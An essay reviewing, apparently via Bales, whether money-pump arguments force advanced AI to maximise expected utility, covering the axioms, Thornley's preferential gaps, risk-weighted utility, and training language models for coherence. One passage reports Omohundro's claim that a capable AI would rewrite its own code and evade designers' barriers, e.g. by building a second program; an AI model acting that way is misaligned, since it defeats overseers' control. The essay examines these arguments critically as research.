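Tests of current AI systems are uncertain evidence about far more capable machines, but Bales examines an argument that does not rely on tests. According to this argument, if an agent does not maximise expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. A very capable machine would not accept those trades, so it must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI.

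Even if training or competition pushed machines to stop accepting such trades, they would not necessarily maximise expected utility. An agent can avoid every sure loss of this kind without doing so, although some departures from expected utility theory are much harder to defend than others.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The theory rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect gives a probability for each possible outcome, so leaving an umbrella at home might be a prospect with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B. A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent, valuing the two exactly equally. The expression *p*A + (1 − *p*)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise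 C. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two prospects, if only as exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences form a single order, as heights do.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, neither of them 0 or 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C. The agent will risk C for a good enough chance of A, but will stay with B if the risk is too high.
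- Independence: if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for any C and any *p* between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that makes the following true of any two prospects X and Y:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

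Mathematicians call this a representation theorem, meaning a proof that an agent satisfying certain axioms behaves as if maximising some objective.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a trip to Rome to a weekend at home, and a weekend at home to having flu. If we give Rome a utility of 1 and flu a utility of 0, we can find the utility of the weekend at home by offering a choice between it and a gamble with a chance *p* of Rome and otherwise flu. By continuity, the person will take the gamble if *p* is high enough and refuse it if *p* is low enough. By completeness, they will either have a preference or be indifferent at every value in between. If they are indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the weekend at home has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace the weekend at home with that gamble in any larger prospect, so we can calculate the prospect's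 utility by multiplying and adding probabilities of Rome.

The theorem does not show that any person or machine satisfies the axioms, and it is not about trades or losses. To conclude that capable machines will maximise expected utility, we need a further argument that they will satisfy all four axioms. The usual argument relies on money pumps.

### A money pump in dollars

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent with a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an example set in 1955. An academic can have one of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But the academic prefers C to A, because C pays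 $1,000 more.

The academic starts with contract A. The dean hints that $20 would turn it into C, and the academic pays. The academic then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A, ending up with the original contract and $60 less. The dean can then begin again. In Omohundro's version, an agent always prefers another of three cities to the one it is in, so it keeps paying to travel in a circle.

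An academic who knew the dean's plan could escape it by backward induction, which means predicting one's later choices and working back from them. At the last offer, the academic would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the middle offer therefore leads to A at a total cost of $60, while refusing it leaves them with C at a total cost of $20. The academic prefers C to A, so they would refuse and end up paying only $20 for a job they prefer to the one they started with.

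However, a cleverer dean can exploit an academic who plans ahead. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance. First, the academic can pay $20 to keep A and end the conversation. If they refuse, the dean will offer to exchange A for B at no charge. If they refuse that too, the dean will offer to exchange A for C at no charge. The academic would accept the last offer, so the second is in effect a choice between B and C, and they would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. The academic would rather have A with $20 less, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had.

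Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that earlier pumps against agents with foresight assumed the agent would go on trusting its own rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The dean's second scheme avoids this weakness, because at every stage the choice that backward induction recommends ends the conversation.

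*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) emphasises that cyclic preferences are only one way to violate transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C can also lose money. Starting with C, it pays $1 for B and another $1 for A, then accepts $1 to go back to C because the extra dollar breaks the tie, which leaves it with C again and $1 poorer. This works only if a dollar is enough to break the tie, and a dollar does not settle every choice that an agent finds difficult.

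Money-pump arguments also need premises that are not mathematical. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely anyone like the dean is to turn up. Finally, he assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has already passed up. The dispute about completeness depends on this last premise, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

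### Options that an agent does not rank

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that AI safety researchers had been citing theorems that do not exist. Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a proof that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Dutch-book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, concerns dominated strategies but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

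Completeness needs an argument, because an agent can choose between A and B, even at random, without preferring one or being indifferent between them. Imagine someone choosing between two jars, each containing ten dollar bills. They are indifferent, so adding a dollar to either jar would make them choose that one. Now imagine someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They have no preference here either, but adding a dollar to the egg may not help them decide. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap persists when one option improves slightly, and an agent with even one gap violates completeness.

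Philosophers have long used small improvements, like the extra dollar, to argue that preferences can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that these arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and might reveal one only if the preferences were complete.

The simplest pump against incomplete preferences has two steps. The agent owns the egg (A) and can exchange it for the album (B). If it does, it can then exchange the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either of them, so it has no preference against either exchange. If it makes both, it ends up with the egg and one dollar less.

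But nothing forces the agent to make both exchanges. Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg. According to Thornley, the policy blocks every possible money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

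The proof of that second claim assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the offers in advance, and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the remaining options are B and C. If B is worse than A and C is worse than B, the policy rules out B and forces the agent to take C, against its preference. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than the one it turned down. An agent that reasons backwards would have foreseen this and kept A, so it never reaches that point.

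If Thornley is right about completeness, this also undermines Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume complete preferences. Gustafsson's arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak version of independence are unaffected, because neither needs completeness.

### A pump that leaves no choice

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump is a poor way to make money, since the agent may keep the album. But he derives a general rule of caution from it, and then uses that rule against the agent.

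The derivation starts with the second exchange. Choosing the egg minus a dollar over the album cannot be irrational, because the agent does not prefer the album, and the original egg is a sunk cost. Yet making both exchanges is irrational, since the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept. Gustafsson argues that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, which here can only be the first exchange. He adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so giving up the egg is irrational even if the agent would then keep the album. The general rule is that it is irrational to give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of it and cannot give you anything you prefer to it.

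Now suppose a dealer announces four offers to the owner of the egg. Accepting any one of them ends the negotiation, and an owner who refuses all four keeps the egg for free.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the owner has no preference and might accept. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to the album minus $1, and could not lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so under the rule of caution the owner must accept the third offer. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the album. The owner has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, so they might accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer could then lead to the egg minus $2, and could not lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg minus $1. Under the rule, the owner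 must therefore accept the first offer, and they pay $1 for an egg they already own.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An owner who refused the album when it cost nothing will not later pay $1 for it, and an owner who refused to pay $1 for the egg will not later pay $2. Refusing every offer is therefore safe. A commenter on the post also objected to the rule of caution itself. Suppose someone cannot rank apples against bananas. The rule implies that they should take a banana rather than face a later choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. This treats a small risk as a tie-breaker, even though the person does not consider apples and bananas equally good.

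Gustafsson would reply that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because it makes the agent's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. This objection has some force as a point about rationality, since people who refuse a good offer today because they missed a better one yesterday are making a mistake. But their mistake is to act against their current preferences. When an agent has no preference between the remaining options, something else has to settle the choice, and avoiding a needless loss seems a perfectly good reason. The objection matters even less as a point about machines. Thornley notes that anyone predicting the behaviour of advanced AI would have to assume that such systems *will* ignore past options, and a system that followed the policy would be a counterexample even if the policy were irrational.

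### Would the gaps close in practice?

Thornley's post drew many objections. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the title was wrong because the theorems obviously have something to do with coherence. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "coherence". Habryka also asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested several: a system that would need too much computation to rank every option, one that has learned humans' incomplete preferences, and one that does nothing in situations unlike those in its training.

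Charlie Steiner argued that an agent following the policy would eventually look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it can no longer accept a worse version of the album, and each choice adds another such restriction. The reply was that the agent may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album. After a wide enough variety of decisions, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

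Yudkowsky said that the important question was whether an agent follows dominated strategies, not whether it fits a particular mathematical representation. In his view, an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by losing money. This is a serious problem for some policies, such as trading only for things the agent strictly prefers to what it has. Suppose an agent with this policy could exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It would refuse the first exchange and never get the dollar. But an agent that looks ahead could plan both exchanges and collect the dollar without ranking the egg against the album.

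The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once defended that cautious trading policy, but changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). He argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to more complete ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent will own the egg or the album. On heads, it will own the egg and can exchange it for the album plus a dollar. On tails, it will own the album and can exchange it for the egg plus a dollar. It has no preference for either exchange on its own, so it might refuse both. But refusing both gives it an even chance of the egg or the album, while accepting both gives it the same chance plus a dollar. It should therefore decide before the toss to accept both.

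This gives such an agent a good reason to plan ahead, but it does not show that the agent must fill every gap in its preferences. It could adopt this one plan and still leave the egg and the album unranked in all its other decisions. Such plans would bring its behaviour closer to completeness to an extent that depends on how many opportunities of this kind it meets.

Thornley also made two concessions. The first was to limit the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down an option. Without this limit, if an agent refused $50 for its lottery ticket and the ticket then lost, the policy would forbid it to accept $49, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. The second concession was that real machines may not know what offers they will get. An agent that is wrong about future offers can end up with less than it could have had, even if its preferences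 are complete. For example, it might give up A because it expects a choice between A− and something better than A, and then find that the alternative to A− is even worse.

Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an advanced machine behaves, but he does not defend this at length. For an agent that can foresee its trades and remember what it has refused, Thornley's argument is the stronger one.

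### Caring about risk

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais described four lotteries, with the following prizes:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have a million for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, where they will probably get nothing either way. But L1 and L2 give the same prize as each other in the 89% column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the two choices are identical. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers L1 to L2 to prefer L3 to L4 as well, so no utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both of the common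 preferences.

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that such preferences can be rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she replaced expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, the agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

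Let *r*(*p*) be *p*², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. L1 is worth 1. In L2, the chance of getting at least $1 million is 0.99, and the chance of getting $5 million is 0.1, so L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.99. L3 is worth 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012, and L4 is worth 0.1² × 2, or 0.02. The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do.

Gustafsson constructs a money pump against anyone with these preferences, which includes agents who follow Buchak's theory. Suppose an agent will play L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $100. The agent would accept in either case. But with or without the exchanges, its overall chances before the toss are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent can therefore see before the toss that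 it will spend $100 without changing these chances. If the dealer then offers to go away for $50, the agent will pay, and it will have lost $50 for certain.

A defender of Buchak's theory can reply that the agent should plan to refuse both exchanges and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects this reply because the agent prefers to make the exchange once the coin has landed, and he argues that it is irrational to act against what one prefers at the time, all things considered. If the plan instead changes the agent's preferences, the agent avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the reply was meant to defend.

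These objections are much stronger here than against Thornley's policy. An agent with a preferential gap can follow its policy without ever choosing an option it likes less than another, while the risk-averse agent has to refuse an exchange it wants. Still, the objections concern what is rational, and a machine that reliably carried out its plans would keep its $50 whether or not doing so was rational.

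### A penny against any risk

Even if the money pumps for the other three axioms work, nobody has found one for continuity. Bales considers this the clearest failure in the argument that unexploitable agents must maximise expected utility.

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death. This person prefers one candy bar for certain to any gamble between two candy bars and death, even if the probability of death is one in a trillion.

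Bales sets out the closest thing to a money pump for such preferences. Let A− be two candy bars minus a penny, and assume that the person still prefers this to one candy bar. Then, for every probability *p* below 1:

A− ≻ B ≻ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C

Suppose the person faces a gamble with a 10% risk of death and a 90% chance of two candy bars. They would pay a penny to have the two candy bars for certain. They would pay the same amount however small the risk of death became, even if it were one in a trillion.

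Paying the penny is not a sure loss, because it removes a risk the person really faced, though it may look like an odd way to spend money. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". To complete the case for continuity, he has to add a principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in one's chances. He finds this principle compelling, but admits that it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could have kept for free.

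### Repairing the argument

Bales considers three ways to rescue a version of the argument. One is to claim that advanced machines would avoid these near-exploitations as well as real ones, which he doubts. A machine designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. It still would not be easy to take advantage of such a machine. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

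Another way to repair the argument is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation arguments support it. Bales thinks this is worth taking seriously, because a model can be informative even if one of its assumptions is not strictly true. Expected utility theory would then be a convenient approximation to how an advanced machine behaves, and the argument from exploitation would support only part of the theory.

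The remaining option is to drop the axioms that exploitation arguments cannot support. Mathematicians have developed models of choice that drop continuity, and some that drop completeness as well. Several people discussing Thornley's post suggested representing an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers A to B only if every function in the set ranks A higher, and it has a preferential gap between them if the functions disagree.

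Bales worries that such models may allow too many choices to be useful for prediction. If one of an agent's utility functions ranks the egg above the album and another ranks the album above the egg, the model does not predict which the agent will choose. With Thornley's policy added, it predicts only that an agent that has turned down the egg will not later choose the egg minus a dollar.

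## Would self-improvement, training or competition make a machine more rational than people?

An agent can avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility, so the threat of exploitation does not force machines to become ideal decision-makers. They could still become much more rational than people, who fall well short of the ideal. Some writers expect machines to repair their own faults, or expect developers and competition to remove those faults. Others point out that machines do not get tired or moody, and that developers can train them to be coherent. These arguments are largely independent, so one could be right even if the rest fail.

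### Machines that repair themselves

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would look for its own irrationalities and remove them. In his argument, a system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and once it is capable enough, one of those actions is to change its own software. A better algorithm would help with everything the system did from then on, so finding one would be worth a lot of effort. A bad change would also last, especially if it altered the system's goals, so the system would study itself closely before changing anything. It would then find preferences that could lead it to waste resources.

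Irrationality is also a disadvantage in evolution and in markets. If a trader has inconsistent preferences, rivals have an incentive to find the inconsistency and take the trader's money. But Omohundro points out that these pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Misreading medical tests did not kill people's ancestors, so natural selection did not make people good at interpreting them. A machine that examined its own design could look for every possible weakness, including those that no rival had yet discovered.

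Omohundro also thinks designers could not prevent this. If they blocked a machine's access to its own code, it would try to get around the barrier, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself.

However, Omohundro says that the machine would remove all its irrationalities only if this is "not too expensive in terms of resources", which weakens the conclusion considerably. A capable system could face an enormous number of possible choices, and checking them all for consistency might use far more resources than the mistakes would waste. The argument therefore supports only the removal of irrationalities that waste a lot of resources. The machine would still have an advantage over evolution, because it could fix a weakness before anyone exploited it.

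A machine also has to inspect itself using the judgement it already has, so an overconfident system might well conclude that its confidence was justified. People have the same difficulty, which is one reason they ask others to check their work.

### Would an incoherent machine want a coherent successor?

Bales doubts that we should expect machines to rewrite themselves, and instead considers an AI that helps train its successor. If the AI has cyclic preferences, it may have good reason to leave the cycle in place.

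Suppose an AI manages a park with an empty field. It prefers an orchard to a pond, a pond to a meadow, and a meadow to an orchard, and it would pay $20 to replace any of these with the one it prefers. A successor with the same preferences could pay $60 to replace a meadow with a pond, the pond with an orchard, and the orchard with the same meadow it started with. The AI therefore considers giving its successor a consistent ranking, with the orchard first, the pond second and the meadow last.

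If the field is a meadow, this successor will pay $20 to turn it into an orchard. The AI prefers the meadow, so it would see this as spending money to make the park worse. Reversing a different preference creates a similar problem. For instance, a successor that ranks the pond above the orchard will pay to dig up an orchard that the AI wanted to keep. The AI could also make its successor indifferent between all three uses, but the successor would then accept $1 to replace a pond with a meadow, which the AI would have paid $20 to avoid.

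In the AI's view, then, both kinds of successor can waste money. The cyclic one does if someone offers it the right series of trades, and the consistent one does whenever it faces the choice on which the two disagree. If that choice comes up often and such trades are rare, the AI should keep its cyclic preferences. Bales notes that this reasoning assumes the AI cares about the field no matter who manages it, and not only about its own choices.

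Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has raised the more basic question of whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. An agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with still wants each trade. It can describe the result as a loss of money or as a series of improvements that were each worth the price. Grace asks why the agent should reform because of the first description and ignore the second.

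Incoherence in one preference can spread to others. Imagine an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would not mind exchanging $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so it implicitly values $1 and $2 equally. If it values apples this way however much money it has, it can repeat the exchanges and lose any amount without objecting. Grace compares this to logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any evaluation can justify becoming either more or less coherent.

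People do not seem to reason like this. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent over time. This is probably because they hold some preferences much more firmly than others. Someone who is certain that more money is better, other things being equal, will give up a vague opinion about apples first. A machine that also held some preferences more firmly would have a reason to revise weaker ones that conflicted with them. But it might instead avoid the costly trades and keep the cycle in its preferences.

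### Pressure from developers and competitors

A machine might become more rational whatever its goals. Bales sets out an argument from "optimisation power", the work and resources that go into making a system capable. Developers work hard to improve their systems, keeping the most capable and abandoning the rest. Investors and customers also favour capable systems. AI speeds up the process by producing training data and finding better training methods. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all this effort should make machines less exploitable.

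Bales accepts that the effort pushes in this direction, but doubts that it would make machines immune. Companies also face fierce competition, and yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent. Imagine a board choosing a city for a new office:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
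| Alice | Madrid | Oslo | Paris |
| Bob | Oslo | Paris | Madrid |
| Carol | Paris | Madrid | Oslo |

A board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to prefer Oslo to Paris, Bob and Carol prefer Paris to Madrid, and Carol and Alice prefer Madrid to Oslo. Democracies can also cycle over time, as governments with different preferences replace one another. If such cycles were very harmful, successful companies and countries would presumably have found another way to decide. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, since boards and elections serve other purposes and nobody can redesign them as freely as software. But it shows that an organisation can thrive in a competitive world without coherent preferences.

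One reason is that a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. To exploit a machine's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, a rival would have to know about them, want to profit from them, and have some of the mineral to trade. Events could also lead a machine round a cycle without a rival, but Bales thinks this gives the machine a reason to fix only some of its preferences.

Coherence also gives little protection against the usual ways of taking advantage of someone. Fraudsters feed their victims false information, employers with economic power impose bad terms, and countries threaten to invade. These methods can work even when the victim's preferences are consistent. A perfectly coherent machine would still hand over money if a forgery convinced it that it was in debt. However, Bales mentions that machines might exploit one another differently, for example by reading each other's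 source code. Cycles in their preferences would then be easier to find, and a trick that worked on one copy of a system would probably work on all of them.

However, making a system coherent takes resources that developers could use elsewhere. Developers who spend a month removing inconsistent preferences could have spent that month teaching the system about financial markets, which might protect it from far larger losses. Satisfying the axioms also takes computing power. With enough resources, developers could do everything, but Bales doubts that they will have that much.

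Coherence may also be harder for more capable agents. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, possibly because humans notice more distinctions and have preferences about them, so their preferences can conflict in more ways. The same could happen to a machine as its picture of the world becomes more detailed.

Language models also suggest that general progress is not enough to make a machine rational. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answer without written reasoning fail to update their beliefs accurately, across model families and release years, even though developers greatly improved these models in other ways over the same period.

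Bales draws a weaker conclusion, which seems right. Competition and development will push machines towards coherence, but mostly in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. A machine could be much harder to exploit than a person in an ordinary negotiation and still have cyclic preferences about things nobody has offered it.

### Freedom from fatigue and mood

Machines might also be more rational than people because they are more consistent from one day to the next. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included success in training and reoffending after release from prison. In nearly all of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

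This is partly because people do not apply their own knowledge consistently. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated the judgements of individual clinicians, and found that the formulas usually predicted better than the clinicians themselves. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always produced the same prediction from the same information, whereas a clinician's judgement might change with tiredness, distraction or a bad mood.

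Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation noise, in their 2021 book of that name. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same policy to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as between quotes of $7,250 and $12,750. The book uses a standard equation to separate noise from bias, which here means the average error:

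mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose experts value damaged cars £10 too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of £20. Their mean squared error is 10² + 20², or 500. A machine with the same bias and no noise would have a mean squared error of only 100. But a machine that valued every car £25 too high would have one of 625, which is worse than the experts' even though the machine is perfectly consistent. Its errors would also be harder to correct by asking for a second opinion, because another copy of the machine would make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of several people partly cancel out.

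Evidence about simple formulas may also apply only partly to a generally intelligent machine. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg will ignore the formula. A generally intelligent machine would have to account for the broken leg and countless other facts that no designer had listed in advance. This flexibility would also let irrelevant details affect its answers. Language models do not get tired, but they usually select words partly at random. Developers can switch off the randomness, but that does not remove framing effects or the errors that models learn from human text.

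Machines don't get tired or have moods, so they have a clear advantage in judging large numbers of similar cases. On unfamiliar problems, this matters less than whether they are inconsistent for other reasons.

### Training for coherence

Developers could also aim for coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes penalising AI systems for violating the axioms of rational choice. Developers would generate artificial choice problems, give them to the system, and measure how far its responses depart from the axioms. They could use the result as a test score or add it to training as a penalty. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the system's responses are consistent with one another.

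Representation theorems guarantee that if a set of responses satisfies the axioms, some objective explains it. A score of zero therefore means that no further test of the same responses could show that they are irrational by that standard. Andrews describes three penalties.

The penalty for incoherent beliefs is the largest sure loss that a bettor could impose for each pound at stake. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. Those probabilities make 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. The system would pay £1.10 for the pair and get back £1 either way. The loss is 10p on two £1 tickets, so the penalty is 0.05.

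The penalty for inconsistent preferences is calculated from shopping choices. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and the system spends £10 on two apples and four pears. When the prices are swapped, it spends £10 on four apples and two pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for £8, so the first choice implies that it prefers the first basket and the second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost 80% or more of the budget. The penalty is the remaining 20%, or 0.2.

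Beliefs and preferences can each look consistent alone but not together, so the remaining penalty tests them jointly. Suppose tickets that pay out in rain cost £2, tickets that pay out in sunshine cost £1, and the system spends £10 on four rain tickets and two sun tickets. Later, with the prices reversed and £100 to spend, it buys 20 rain tickets and 40 sun tickets. The system passes the shopping test, because it could not have afforded the second set of tickets the first time. But a risk-averse agent would buy more of the expensive tickets than the cheap ones only if it thought the weather they pay out in was at least twice as likely. The first purchase therefore requires believing that rain is at least twice as likely as sunshine, and the second requires the reverse, so no single set of beliefs explains both.

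Andrews has not trained a system with these penalties, but cites experiments in which other kinds of training made models more rational. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend flights to simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was told which one the customer preferred. It had to work out from these choices how much the customer cared about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The researchers then tested it on new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly was right 81% of the time after five rounds.

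Three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families scored 37% or 38% after five rounds, and had learned almost nothing since the first. The researchers trained one version of each model on the customers' true choices and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations. Models trained on the true choices scored 53% to 62%, while those trained on the recommendations scored 68% to 76%, even though the program was often wrong in the early rounds. The recommendations were better training in weighing evidence because they were based on what the evidence supported at each stage, whereas a true choice could be one that nobody could have worked out yet.

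Human participants scored 47%, so the trained models were clearly better than people at the flight task. The comparison favours the models, since they had practised on thousands of conversations and the people had not. The same training also raised scores in a similar task with hotels, from 36–41% to 59–66%, and helped the models to recommend real products in a simulated online shop.

The models might have learned only to imitate the program's answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* by examining the Gemma versions' internal activity. The version trained on the program's answers made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Its internal activity also contained a better estimate of the customer's preferences. When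 the researchers transferred these internal beliefs to the other version, its recommendations became more Bayesian, though still less so than the first version's. Training had apparently changed both what the model believed and how it used those beliefs.

Training for accuracy can also improve coherence, but less reliably. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small Qwen model on about 50,000 questions about events in the news. The model gave an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. Part of its reward was a score of 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. On average, the model scores best when *q* matches its actual chance of being right. For example, if that chance is 0.5, it averages 0.25 by reporting 0.5 but only 0.09 by reporting 0.9.

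The trained model made better forecasts and became more consistent overall, although the paper gives conflicting figures for the gain in consistency. Its main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, while its detailed results show 15% and 4%. The detailed results also show that the model became worse at one of the simplest checks, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Violations rose by 46% on the first measure.

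When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence every time. This weakens the argument from developers' efforts, because work that makes a system more accurate can make it less rational in another respect.

Coherence is also easy to achieve without good judgement. A system that always treated every outcome as equally likely, and always divided its budget equally between the options, would incur none of Andrews's three penalties, even though it would ignore all evidence. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training.

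In some conditions, though, making answers fit together does make them more accurate. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that improve a language model without outside feedback. These methods look for a set of answers to many questions that the model rates as most probable as a whole, so that each answer makes the others more likely. They argue that this works when the model's original training has already given it a good picture of the world, because true answers then tend to support one another. If the training text contains a widespread error, answers that repeat it may support one another just as well.

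## How rational can a machine with limited computing power be?

Training can make a machine's beliefs and choices more coherent, but no physical machine can follow Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility exactly in a world as complicated as ours, because the calculations would take too long. A realistic standard of rationality therefore has to allow for limited time, memory and computing power. Researchers have proposed several such standards.

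### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

Suppose a machine describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether a shop is open. These facts can combine in 2^30 ways, which gives about a billion possible states of the world. To follow Bayes' rule without shortcuts, the machine needs a credence for every state and must revise all of them whenever it learns something. To choose an act, it must also calculate each option's expected utility across all these states.

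A computer that processes a billion states per second would need about a second for each act. But every added fact doubles the number of states. With 60 facts, the same computer would need 37 years for each act. With 90 facts, which would barely describe a small office, it would need 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

The machine can take shortcuts when most facts have little to do with one another. If all 30 are independent, it needs only 30 credences and can multiply them. More realistically, it can use a network that records which facts directly affect which others. But exact reasoning with such networks is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that stays reasonably fast on every large input. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

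### Behaving "as if"

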